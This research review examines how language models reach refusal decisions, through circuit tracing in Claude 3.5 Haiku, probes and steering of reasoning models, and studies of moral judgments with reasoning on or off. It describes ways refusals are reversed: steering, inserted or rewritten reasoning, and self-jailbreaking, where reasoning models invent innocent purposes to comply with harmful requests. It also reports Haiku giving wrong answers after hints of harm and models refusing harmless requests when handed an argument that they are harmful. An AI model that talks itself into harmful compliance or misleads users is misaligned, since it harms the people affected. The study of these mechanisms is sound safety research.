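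### How Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to advertise bleach and ammonia

None of these studies shows how a model gets from the words of a request to a verdict. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a stand-in for parts of Haiku out of 30 million features, each responding to a fairly specific pattern, often a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph showing which active features influenced one another and the next word. They then suppressed or strengthened the features in Haiku itself to see whether its answer changed as they expected from the graph.

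Their simplest example is a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". It had taken an intermediate step without writing it down, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

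They used the same method on a request for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku would advertise either product alone, but it refused to advertise the mixture, which produces chloramine, a toxic gas. In the graph, features for the two chemicals and for cleaning activated features for the dangers of mixing the chemicals. Those danger features activated features for harmful requests, which activated features for refusing. The refusal features led to the "I" that usually begins Haiku's refusals.

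Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed different groups of features, with these results:

| Suppressed features | Haiku's reply |
|---|---|
| None | A refusal |
| The dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful requests | A public safety warning about toxic vapours |
| A conversation between a person and an assistant | An immediate warning |

When Haiku replied with a safety warning, it no longer treated the request as one to refuse, but it still represented the specific danger and wrote about that instead. The features for refusing and for acting as an assistant normally held back those for warning the user. The researchers suspect that post-training pushed Haiku so strongly towards its standard apology that it suppressed an appropriate warning.

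Warnings about mixing bleach and ammonia are common on the web, so Haiku may have recalled the danger rather than worked it out from the chemistry. But it still had to connect that fact to a request that mentioned no danger, and then treat advertising the mixture as harmful. If an alarming word had triggered the refusal, Haiku would not have needed to represent the particular danger. Haiku made this short inference without writing any of it down before refusing.

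The steps also did not always connect. In another example, a user disguised the subject of a dangerous request, and Haiku began to answer but stopped after a sentence. Early in the reply, features for the dangerous subject were active but had not combined with the features for a request for instructions, so the features for harmful requests stayed weak until Haiku had stated the task in its own words. A quick verdict that depends on several facts can fail because the model never combines them, even when it represents each one.

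### Where the general "harmful request" feature comes from

Lindsey and colleagues also estimated how features influence one another across prompts. Features for particular kinds of harm, such as assassination or blackmail, fed into features for harmful requests of many kinds. The specific features were active mostly in text like the pretraining data, while the general ones were active mainly when a person asked an assistant for something harmful.

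The researchers suggest that Haiku learned about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connected them to a general signal that leads to refusal. As further evidence, they found very few refusal features when they built the features from pretraining text alone. The idea also fits OLMo-3, which learned to distinguish moral from neutral text early in pretraining but learned when to refuse mostly in post-training.

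If Lindsey and colleagues are right, a fast refusal can draw on much of what a model has learned about the world, even though the model learned to refuse late in training and does so in stock wording. This may also explain why Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more across categories than refusal directions did. But Lindsey and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis, and they did not track how the connections formed during Haiku's training.

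### The limits of circuit tracing

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that the successful cases they published are a biased sample. Refusals caused by a clear chain of concepts may be easier to trace than refusals with more scattered causes, so we can't tell from the bleach example how common such inferences are.

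The stand-in also reproduces Haiku's activations imperfectly, and the graphs include the difference as error terms that nobody can interpret. The method takes as given Haiku's attention, the mechanism that lets a model bring information forward from earlier words, so it cannot explain why Haiku attended to one part of a request and not another. It also cannot readily explain why a feature stayed inactive, which is what we would want to know when a model fails to refuse.

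The experiments on Haiku make up for some of this, since the replies in the table came from the real model. But in related experiments on questions Haiku couldn't answer, researchers often had to change features far more than they vary naturally to get an effect. Lindsey and colleagues took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Each graph also explains only one word. For the bleach request, that word was the opening "I", a reasonable choice because Haiku nearly always begins refusals with it. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which studies how models respond to suicidal thoughts, uses an open tool to build graphs for several words in a reply and merge them. The merged graph gives more weight to features that matter throughout the reply than to those that matter for a single word.

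The steering experiments and the bleach case together are good evidence that an early signal can cause a refusal and that an unwritten inference sometimes produces that signal. The evidence for the signal is much broader, because researchers have steered refusal in many models. The best evidence for the inference comes from a few traced examples in one small model from 2024. Nobody has measured what share of fast refusals involve such an inference and what share come from a learned association with the wording.

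### When a hint of harm changes a factual answer

A harm signal can also affect a reply that contains no refusal. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When each question followed a statement suggesting that the user meant to use the answer to cause harm, Haiku's accuracy fell to 48.1%. They present these results as preliminary.

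Haiku generally represented the right answer even though it failed to give it. In about 93% of cases, a feature that marks correct answers was more active on the correct answer than on the wrong one, so the hint of harm had generally not confused Haiku about the facts.

The researchers traced the failure to attention. Normally, certain parts of the model attend to the correct answer and carry it forward to the reply. After a harmful statement, a feature they call "refuse and redirect" interfered with this process. Both answers then received similar attention, and the model often gave the wrong one. In ordinary conversations, the same feature is active when Haiku detects harm and offers an alternative. Suppressing the feature restored accuracy to 93%.

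The harm signal may have disrupted Haiku's answering without any plan to deceive, even though the result looks like a decision to mislead a dangerous user. If Haiku had planned to give the wrong answer every time, its accuracy should have fallen close to zero. A score near 50% could mean that it withheld the answer in about half of the cases, but guessing would also produce that score, and muddled attention fits guessing better.

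Suppressing a harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not reliably restore accuracy, but strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues think harm detection may be spread across more layers than the response to harm. They found signs of a similar mechanism when users listed medical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis, and when Haiku responded to a request for a fake invoice with a template for a genuine one.

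The base model answered every question correctly even after the harmful statements. Post-training must therefore have produced the effect, but Goel and colleagues do not know whether it created the mechanism or extended one the base model already had.

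## When a model reasons first, does the reasoning decide whether it refuses?

A reasoning model's chain of thought seems to decide whether it refuses some requests, while for others the model's activations seem to have already settled the verdict. When a model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it, the reasoning largely decides the outcome. But many requests get the same outcome nearly every time, and researchers can often predict that outcome before the reasoning starts.

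### One request, five chains of thought

Yamaguchi and colleagues collected 1,946 requests from five standard test sets, some clearly harmful and some borderline. They added 500 more borderline requests to measure spread, because some models refused too many of the original requests to show any variation. Each model wrote up to five reasoning traces for each request and five answers from each trace. A judge model that saw only the request and the answer scored each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a specific and convincing reply).

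Three of the four models learned to reason by imitating a larger model's text. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment. The table gives each model's average score and the average standard deviation of its scores, first across all answers to a request and then among answers from the same reasoning trace.

| Model | Average score | Spread across all answers | Spread within a trace |
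|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the reasoning trace fixed roughly halved the spread in the two DeepSeek students, cut it by 38% in Qwen3-8B and almost eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B. Once GPT-OSS-20B has written its reasoning, we can be nearly certain whether it will refuse.

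Averages like these can exaggerate the effect of the trace. Suppose a model gives 25 answers to a request, five from each of five traces, and all but one are refusals. The overall standard deviation is about 0.20, but the average within a trace is 0.08, because four of the traces contain no variation. The standard deviation would fall by more than half even if the trace had no influence on the one answer that complied.

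Requests with evenly mixed outcomes give much better evidence. On the identity-theft request, two of the Llama student's five traces led to compliance every time, and the other three led to refusal every time. If traces made no difference, the 10 compliant answers and 15 refusals would split this cleanly by trace about three times in a million. Every model had a group of requests with this pattern, so the reasoning must affect some refusals.

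But such requests can be rare. GPT-OSS-20B's overall spread of 0.045 is about what we would see if one request in eleven split 60 to 40 and the other ten never varied. The test can't show whether the reasoning mattered for those ten. GPT-OSS-20B was also the only judge, so it scored its own answers as well as the other models'.

### Where in the reasoning the outcome settles

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the sentence that decides whether the model refuses. They cut a reasoning trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. The model wrote ten new continuations from each cut, each with its own answer. If half of the continuations refuse after the third sentence and all of them refuse after the fourth, the fourth sentence probably decided the outcome.

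The results cover two models, with 32 requests for each. In the Llama student, the spread dropped sharply near the start of the reasoning, often after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell gradually over the whole trace.

On the identity-theft request, the Llama student's score averaged 0.98 over 15 continuations of one opening sentence and 0.00 with a close paraphrase. The Qwen student averaged 1.00 and 0.13 with the same two openings. Another opening was less decisive and produced a mixture of refusals and compliant answers, with averages of 0.18 for the Llama student and 0.58 for the Qwen student.

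The reasoning clearly caused these outcomes, but a sentence that only restates the request is hardly a step in deliberation. It seems to cue a learned association, and the model generated that cue itself, partly at random. The gradual pattern in GPT-OSS-20B looks more like deliberation, although many small cues could together produce a similar curve.

Yamaguchi and colleagues selected these requests because their outcomes varied widely between traces but hardly at all within a single trace. The results therefore don't show how often the first sentence settles a refusal in general. On most requests, the outcome may have been largely settled before the reasoning began.

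The contrast between the two models also has several possible explanations. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a student trained to imitate reasoning may learn what reasoning looks like without learning to use it, whereas reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that works. Size may also matter, since GPT-OSS-20B is more than twice as large as the Llama student. The requests may differ too. The examples printed for the Llama student are openly harmful, such as identity theft and fake news meant to cause panic, while those for GPT-OSS-20B are more ambiguous and include a post arguing for a ban on surrogacy. Any model may take longer to decide how to respond to an ambiguous request.

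### Predicting a refusal before the reasoning starts

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about four open reasoning models, two of which Yamaguchi and colleagues had also tested. They trained a probe to predict, from the activations at the first token of the reasoning, whether the final answer would be a refusal. Given one refusal and one compliant answer at random, the probe ranked the refusal higher 84 to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The first token's text predicted refusals far less well, so the signal did not come from the wording of the reasoning. The signal was weak through most of the request and became strong near its end.

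They also cut reasoning traces short and sampled eight answers from each shortened trace. Disagreement among the answers, measured from 0 (all match) to 1 (an even split), was below 0.2 in every model after only a fifth of the reasoning.

Turning reasoning on or off left the most common outcome unchanged for 70 to 97% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. With reasoning on, no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three of the models tended to comply more with both kinds, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

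The reasoning traces often looked more deliberative than they were. Ri and colleagues had other AI models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, compliance or neither. Between 15 and 34% of traces changed sides at least once, but 71 to 92% of those changes had no detectable effect on the answer. About three quarters of the changes came when at least 95% of sampled answers already agreed. When a change did have an effect, it nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text was leaning. These models do therefore deliberate about refusals, but rarely.

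These findings conflict less with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues than the two conclusions suggest. Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of requests, including many with obvious answers, while the sentence-by-sentence test used only requests with mixed outcomes. A probe can classify most requests correctly without showing why GPT-OSS-20B sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same request. The probes also misclassified about one in eight to one in four cases, so the reasoning could still affect whether the model refuses.

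Early prediction doesn't work for every kind of decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues could usually predict a model's choice to use a tool before it reasoned, but *Why2Speak* (2026) found a different pattern in a model choosing whether to act or abstain. For the first three quarters of the reasoning, a probe of the model's activations scored between 0.64 and 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing, and did no better than a prediction from the text alone. The probe's score jumped to 0.976 at the end of the reasoning, but by then the model had written out its reasons, and the probe may just have picked them up from the activations.

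### Steering with the reasoning kept, removed or rewritten

Changing the activations and the reasoning separately compares the two influences more directly. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) did this with the Llama student and 100 harmful requests that it had refused. The researchers steered the model away from refusal and either kept its original reasoning, removed it or let the model write new reasoning. In a final run, they turned the steering off and gave the model the reasoning it had written under steering.

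| Steering | Reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Original | 0% |
| On | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| On | Removed | 70% |
| On | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| Off | The rewritten version | 48% |

Steering reversed fewer refusals with the original reasoning in place than without it, so that reasoning seems to have prevented many reversals. When the model could write new reasoning, steering also influenced that text, and almost every refusal was reversed. In the traces they inspected, Yang and colleagues found that the original reasoning emphasized ethical objections and the new reasoning omitted them, but they did not test whether the omission caused the additional reversals.

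The final run best isolates the effect of the reasoning because it used the rewritten text without steering. The text alone reversed 48% of the refusals, about half as many as the text and steering together. The model still refused the other 52% of the requests, even though the reasoning it read had nearly always led to compliance, so something in its activations outweighed the text. This result may understate the effect of reasoning, since models often respond weakly to text they would not normally write.

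The 70% figure is harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues list no result for removing the reasoning without steering, and the model might have answered some of those requests anyway. Since the model had initially refused every request, the experiment shows how reasoning can support a refusal but not whether it would ever correct a mistaken one.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also tried erasing the refusal direction in their four models. Compliance with harmful requests rose in all of them, but less reliably than in chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30%. A single direction evidently controls refusal less completely when a model reasons first, as we would expect if the written reasoning partly determines whether the model refuses.

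### When reasoning overrides a sign of harm

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026) proposes a mechanism that determines whether activations or text prevail when they disagree about the verdict. In GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of GPT-OSS-20B, it identifies one direction for harmfulness, which is already active before the reasoning, and another for refusal. A third, the mismatch direction, tracks whether the reasoning fits the request. For example, reasoning about a cake recipe after a request for malware would be a mismatch.

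Steering along the harmfulness direction shifted refusals smoothly, although strong steering damaged the model's abilities. The refusal direction distinguished refusals from compliant answers better than the other two, but steering along it sent the model into endless reasoning. Steering the mismatch signal down made the model comply abruptly, while steering it up produced self-doubt and reasoning that went in circles.

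The researchers also replaced the model's reasoning with harmless text. On some harmful requests, the model stopped refusing only when they combined this with steering the mismatch signal. They conclude that the harmfulness signal acts as an intuition and that the mismatch signal controls whether reasoning can override that intuition.

The combined effect is good evidence that the influence of reasoning depends on some internal check of whether the reasoning fits the request. It is weaker evidence about ordinary refusals, because a model's own reasoning usually fits the request and the mismatch signal may seldom affect the response. Abrupt compliance and endless loops could also mean that steering disrupted the model more generally.

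Reblitz-Richardson found that inserted reasoning could make GPT-OSS-20B refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones. The model refused all seven harmless requests when given an argument that they were harmful. When given an argument that a request was innocent, it answered six out of ten harmful requests that it otherwise always refused, and five out of ten in a repeat. These samples are small, and because a researcher supplied the reasoning, the results show only that reasoning can change a verdict, not how often the model's own reasoning does.

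Some models' own reasoning leads them to comply with harmful requests, without any intervention. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open models with further training in reasoning, mostly about mathematics and code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, but the reasoning versions did so for 60 to 95%. In 20 to 60% of those cases, the chain of thought contained a sentence justifying compliance, for instance by assuming an innocent purpose that the user had never mentioned.

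These models could still recognise harm. In over 85% of the traces with such a sentence, the model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the models classified 95 to 99% of the requests as unsafe. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which a model recognises harmful intent and then overrides that judgment as it reasons.

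This looks like reasoning overcoming a sound intuition, and some of the internal evidence supports that. In one model, the sentences that excused the request tended to weaken a signal of perceived harm and strengthen a signal of compliance. Strengthening the harm signal after such a sentence brought back refusals. But at the end of the request, before any reasoning, the compliance signal was already much higher than in the original model. The extra training may have inclined the model to comply from the start. If so, the innocent purpose it imagined could be an after-the-fact justification for a verdict it was already likely to reach.

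Yong and Bach largely fixed the problem by including just 50 examples of reasoning about safety in further training, after which the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests. The examples probably taught the model to act on harm it already recognised, since so few could hardly have taught it what harm is.

### Refusals that disappear just before the answer

Verdicts can also change at the end of the reasoning. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to distinguish refusals from ordinary answers and applied it to every token of models' reasoning about harmful requests. In models with weak safety training, the refusal score rose and stayed high for most of the reasoning, at about the level of better-trained models. It then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens before the answer, which the paper calls the refusal cliff, and the models often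 complied. Models with better safety training, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop.

They traced the drop to a small share of attention heads, the separate units that carry out a model's attention. Switching off 3% of the heads reduced harmful answers to below 10%. Fine-tuning the Llama student on only the 700 training examples with the largest drops cut its rate of harmful answers on one test from 32% to 5%, while using the full set of about 40,000 cut it to 2.5%.

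Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that removing the reasoning made the Llama student's refusals easier to reverse, but whether reasoning protects refusals depends heavily on which requests the researchers choose. The student had refused all 100 of Yang and colleagues' requests after reasoning, so the reasoning in those cases had supported refusal. A broader set also includes requests where the full reasoning ends in compliance, and stopping the reasoning early can prevent that.

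Yin and colleagues interpret the high score during the reasoning as an intention to refuse that the model then suppresses. But the probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to harmless ones, so it may have been detecting harmful subjects instead. If so, the score would stay high while the model reasoned about a harmful subject and drop when its activations began to represent the answer it was about to give. Chat models show a similar change between the end of a request and the start of the reply.

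*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) gives some support to this second interpretation. The researchers translated a medical model's activations into words for 20 unsafe clinical requests. The model refused 14 and complied with six, but the translations contained similar safety concerns in both groups. Refusal language appeared in only five of the 14 refused cases while the model was reading the request, but in all 14 while it was writing its reply. It never appeared during the replies to the other six. The sample is too small to conclude much, but this model seems to have recognised harm early and settled on refusing late. The weaker models that Yin and colleagues tested may likewise never have formed an intention to refuse, rather than forming one and losing it.

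On either interpretation, the drop happens at a standard sequence of tokens that closes the reasoning and contains no argument. The attention heads draw on earlier text, so what the model wrote may still affect the outcome. But a person reading the trace would find no step where the refusal turned into compliance.

### Which hypothesis fits best

The early-verdict hypothesis, that the verdict is fixed before the reasoning starts, clearly fails for requests that a model refuses only some of the time. The hypothesis predicts stable refusals, but even a refusal that a model gives every time can depend on the reasoning it writes first. Replacing the reasoning reversed about half of the refusals that Yang and colleagues tested, and a similar share of GPT-OSS-20B's consistent refusals in the small experiment by Reblitz-Richardson.

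Probes did well at the first token in all four models that Ri and colleagues tested. They should have done poorly if, as the reasoned-verdict hypothesis holds, the verdict stayed open until the reasoning settled it. The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain why the Llama student still refused half of the requests after reading reasoning that favoured compliance. It best fits GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour on ambiguous requests, where the outcome settled gradually.

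Most of the results fit the starting-point hypothesis, in which an early signal favours one verdict and the reasoning confirms or overrides it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the hypothesis is compatible with almost any mixture of early signals and later changes. If it is right, the requests on which different reasoning traces lead to different outcomes should be mainly those that an early probe scores near the middle. Researchers could test this riskier prediction by running the probe and the repeated traces on the same requests.

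The hypothesis also needs a small amendment for the distilled models. In the Llama student, part of the starting point comes from the first sentence of the reasoning, which varies between attempts, so measuring the model's inclination at the end of the request would miss that part.

### How far small open models speak for frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with between 7 and 20 billion weights because researchers could run these models, read their activations and edit their reasoning. Companies that sell access to their most capable models seldom allow any of this, and Yang and colleagues point out that these companies don't show the unaltered reasoning either.

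Even complete reasoning traces would only partly substitute for activations. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) compared ways to predict from a chain of thought whether the final answer would be safe. A simple probe of the activations did better than people, capable language models and text classifiers that read the reasoning, and it worked well even on early parts of it. An outsider who can read only a frontier model's reasoning may therefore misjudge both what the final answer will be and when it was settled.

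Among the models tested, GPT-OSS is probably the best guide to frontier models, because OpenAI trained it with deliberative alignment and with reinforcement learning methods related to those it used for o3. The distilled students never had that training, and their tendency to settle a refusal in the first sentence may come from imitation. But the most important findings about GPT-OSS rest on limited evidence. The gradual pattern comes from 32 selected requests, and the proposed link between intuition and reasoning comes from a case study of one model.

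*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) tested four models, which it describes as frontier models, on 1,000 harmful requests. The reasoning of all four mostly stayed safe. They rarely explored a harmful line of thought and then returned to a safe answer. This could mean that the verdict was fixed from the start, or that the reasoning quickly confirmed a correct first impression. A model can also deliberate without writing anything harmful, for example by considering whether the user might have a legitimate purpose.

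Model size alone could change the results in either direction. A larger model may infer more before it writes anything, which would make more refusals predictable at the first token. It may also be better at using its reasoning to correct a first impression. Ri and colleagues warn against assuming that larger models will deliberate more about safety, but they did not test much larger models.

The finding that activations and written reasoning both affect refusals is more likely to carry over to frontier models than the relative strength of the two. Each changed refusals in models from different families and with different training. But how much each mattered varied a great deal even among these small models, which gives little basis for estimating it in a frontier model. Developers could measure part of it, because the test with five traces and five answers only requires holding a chain of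 thought fixed and sampling several answers from it, without access to activations.

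## Does reasoning change a model's answers to moral questions?

Models also give moral verdicts in response to harmless questions, such as whether a doctor may break a patient's confidence to protect someone else. Turning reasoning on changes few of these verdicts on well-known dilemmas, but it changes many more when a familiar rule fits the case badly or when the prompt doesn't point out a relevant moral consideration.

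### The same model with reasoning off and on

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models the same 100 scenarios with reasoning off and then on. The scenarios included trolley problems, harmless taboo violations and policy questions such as whether to edit the genes of embryos. Each model used the same weights both times, so differences in training cannot explain a change in its answers. For each scenario, the model gave a verdict and chose the ethical theory that best described its thinking from a list that included utilitarianism and deontology. Madur collected three answers in each mode and compared the majority answers.

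| Model | Verdict changed | Named theory changed | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

In every model, the named theory changed more often than the verdict. Utilitarians and deontologists agree about most cases, so a model can switch theories and still condemn the same act. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* similarly found that, across its 13 models, the choice to break or follow a rule depended mostly on the dilemma and hardly at all on how sophisticated the stated reasoning was on Kohlberg's scale. The named theory is also only the model's own label, which it may have chosen to fit a verdict it had already reached.

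Some of these changes are probably noise. Within one mode, a model's three answers differed on the verdict in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and on the theory in 4 to 22. Taking the majority of three answers removes only part of that variation. Madur did not compare two separate rounds without reasoning, which would have shown how many verdicts change by chance.

The amount of reasoning also varied about eightyfold between models. Claude wrote only 33 tokens, or about two sentences, so the 1% of verdicts it changed is weak evidence of what longer deliberation would do. Gemini wrote much more and changed just as few verdicts, but its "off" setting still allowed a little reasoning. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows how common it is for models to reason very little even when reasoning is turned on. On a low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning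 on 99% of calls. Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven of the 8,000 reasoning tokens it was allowed.

Reasoning can also change a model's yes-or-no answer by reducing its bias toward one word, with no change in its moral view. This bias is Huang's main subject. A model that approves of an act should answer "yes" when asked whether it approves and "no" when asked whether it opposes the act. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer "no" to both. Its bias was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible, and reasoning removed 0.70 of that.

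Huang had ten frontier models rate how acceptable each course of action was in 20 dilemmas, and combined the ratings into a position between −1 and 1. Claude Opus 5's position differed by only 0.06 between no reasoning and maximum reasoning. So at least one recent, capable model takes much the same position on standard dilemmas however much it reasons.

### Scenarios on which the models disagreed

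In Madur's experiment, the five models were not unanimous on 21 scenarios when reasoning was off, including versions of the footbridge case, torture to find a ticking bomb, and autonomous weapons. With reasoning on, agreement rose on ten of these scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. The average number of model pairs with matching answers increased from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. For comparison, six pairs match when four models agree and one dissents, and four pairs match in a three-to-two split.

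If reasoning made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur about 2.6% of the time. But Madur made about 20 comparisons, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one such result by luck would be roughly 40%. Madur acknowledges that the effect is not statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

Part of the effect may also come from how the scenarios were selected. They were chosen because the models had disagreed on them without reasoning, and any disagreements that arose by chance would tend to disappear in a second round, with or without reasoning. Chance would also tend to create disagreement on some scenarios where the models had all agreed, and in four of those 79, a model did disagree with the others once reasoning was on.

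Reasoning also made some models more even-handed. Ten of Madur's cases came in three versions that differed only in a detail such as a person's nationality, religion or criminal record. DeepSeek treated the versions differently in three cases without reasoning and in one with it, while GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two cases to one. We would expect this if reasoning corrected a learned association with a group of people, but the change was only one or two cases per model.

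### When a familiar rule fits badly

In one scenario, a healthy girl is playing in ankle-deep seawater, and an expensive camera is lying in the same water. A robot must choose which to help first, leaving the other for another 30 seconds. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, chose the girl because "human safety takes priority over equipment", though she was in little danger and the camera was being ruined.

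Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 285 questions for *When Protection Overrides Consequences*. In each one, a person or animal faces little risk and an object faces damage. They claim that saving the object prevents the larger physical loss, but not that it is the morally right answer. The table shows how often eight models dealt with the person or animal first, at the lowest and highest reasoning settings tested.

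| Model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 18% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 17% | 5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 44% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% | 28% |
| dots3-note-prev | 32% | 18% |

These shifts are much larger than Madur's, and they look like deliberation correcting an intuition. When the researchers put the person or animal in real danger, or replaced them with a sturdy object, the models nearly always chose whichever faced the greater harm. The models could compare the risks, but a general rule about protecting the living seems to have interfered.

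More reasoning did not steadily improve the models' answers. GPT-5.6 Sol improved most at the first step, from 31% with no reasoning to 6% with a little, and higher settings improved it by only a few more points. MiniMax M3 did slightly worse with a little reasoning than with none. Four human raters chose the object every time, partly because reviewers had already screened the scenes for a clear difference in risk.

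Reasoning can also introduce the rule of putting the person or animal first. Li and colleagues picked eight scenes in which models often did this, and asked about each risk separately before asking for a choice. When Qwen3.5-27B ranked the risks correctly, it still put the person or animal first in 58% of conversations with reasoning on and 23% with it off. In a related test on the same scenes, cutting its reasoning short lowered the figure from 66% to between 28% and 38%.

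The longer reasoning often contained a sentence such as "living beings come before property". Inserting such a sentence into the reasoning of four models made them choose the person or animal 19 to 38 percentage points more often. Inserting a reminder of the physical facts made them choose the object at most about five points more often. In three Qwen models, removing such a sentence when the model had written it unprompted made the model choose the person or animal 10 to 15 points less often. The written reasoning evidently affected these verdicts, sometimes because the model followed a slogan instead of a correct comparison.

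### When the model has to notice what is at stake

Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026), in *HarvestBench*, had models drive tractors on a simulated farm. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used a little fuel. The researchers told the model in one version that its score would include its morality, without saying what counted as moral, and did not mention morality in the other.

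| Model | Instructions | Animals driven over, reasoning on | Animals driven over, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mention morality | 4.5% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Do not mention it | 98.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | Mention morality | 5.4% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | Do not mention it | 91.0% | 98.3% |

Reasoning changed Haiku's behaviour almost completely, but only when the instructions gave it a reason to think about morality. In the sample Brazilek and colleagues print, Haiku reasoned from the idea of a moral agent that it should not hurt a pig. Without the moral instruction, it reasoned that the pig was "just an obstacle". Also without that instruction, DeepSeek V3.1 considered whether it was supposed to avoid animals, but decided against avoiding them because nobody had mentioned a penalty.

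The models may just have been trying to score points, since they were told that morality was one of the things that would count. But the instructions never mentioned animals as part of the score, so the models had to make that connection themselves, and these two usually didn't when they wrote nothing first. More capable models may have less need to write first. Claude Sonnet 5 hit 20% of the animals on its lowest reasoning setting and 10% on its highest, while Claude Opus 4.8 hit 0.6% on every setting.

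In one of the open models Reblitz-Richardson tested, just naming the relevant norm moved the model's choices towards its own moral judgment about a third as far as reasoning about the stakes did. Part of the benefit of deliberation may come from mentioning the norm rather than from elaborate argument.

### Does reasoning favour the greater good?

Greene's theory predicts that reflection moves verdicts towards the greater good, but tests on models only partly support this. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave more utilitarian answers to trolley problems than GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. Himmelreich repeated their test with four OpenAI models and several wordings in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026).

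In the switch case, the difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning models came from the wording. GPT-4o answered yes only 14% of the time when asked "Should I pull the lever?", mostly because it refused or gave no clear answer. It answered yes at least 99% of the time, about as often as the reasoning models, when Himmelreich described the case in full or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The low rate on the first question therefore came from GPT-4o declining to give advice, and is little evidence of how it judged the act.

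The footbridge case fits Greene's account better. When given a full description, the reasoning models o3-mini and o3 approved of pushing the stranger in 71% and 43% of runs, while the other two models never did. Yet GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason before answering, called pushing permissible 92% of the time when asked in neutral terms. These older models also differ in more than whether they reason, so their training could explain the gap. GPT-4o's approval rate for pulling the lever also fell from 30% to 14% in nine days on an identical prompt.

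In *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral dilemmas, all ten models pulled the lever in over 90% of runs, but nine failed to push the stranger in more than half, even under instructions that required them to choose the greater good. This matches the human verdicts Greene set out to explain, but it isn't evidence that models have a fast process and a slow one. They could have learned the pattern from the many people who have written that they would pull the lever and not push.

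Madur compared five models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the share of answers labelled utilitarian rose by about five percentage points in DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 and hardly changed in the other three. None of these changes was statistically clear, and GPT-5.5 also used the deontological label slightly more often. *Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, also found shifts in both directions. On trolley problems, taboos and conflicts between principles for AI, models without reasoning were closer to human intuitions, while reasoning models leaned towards consequences or rules, sometimes at the expense of autonomy and privacy.

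The paper treats this as a sign that reasoning can lead models away from human values. That follows only if people's intuitions are the right standard, and people often revise their intuitions after thinking. We would expect a model that has absorbed how people usually react to agree with those intuitions.

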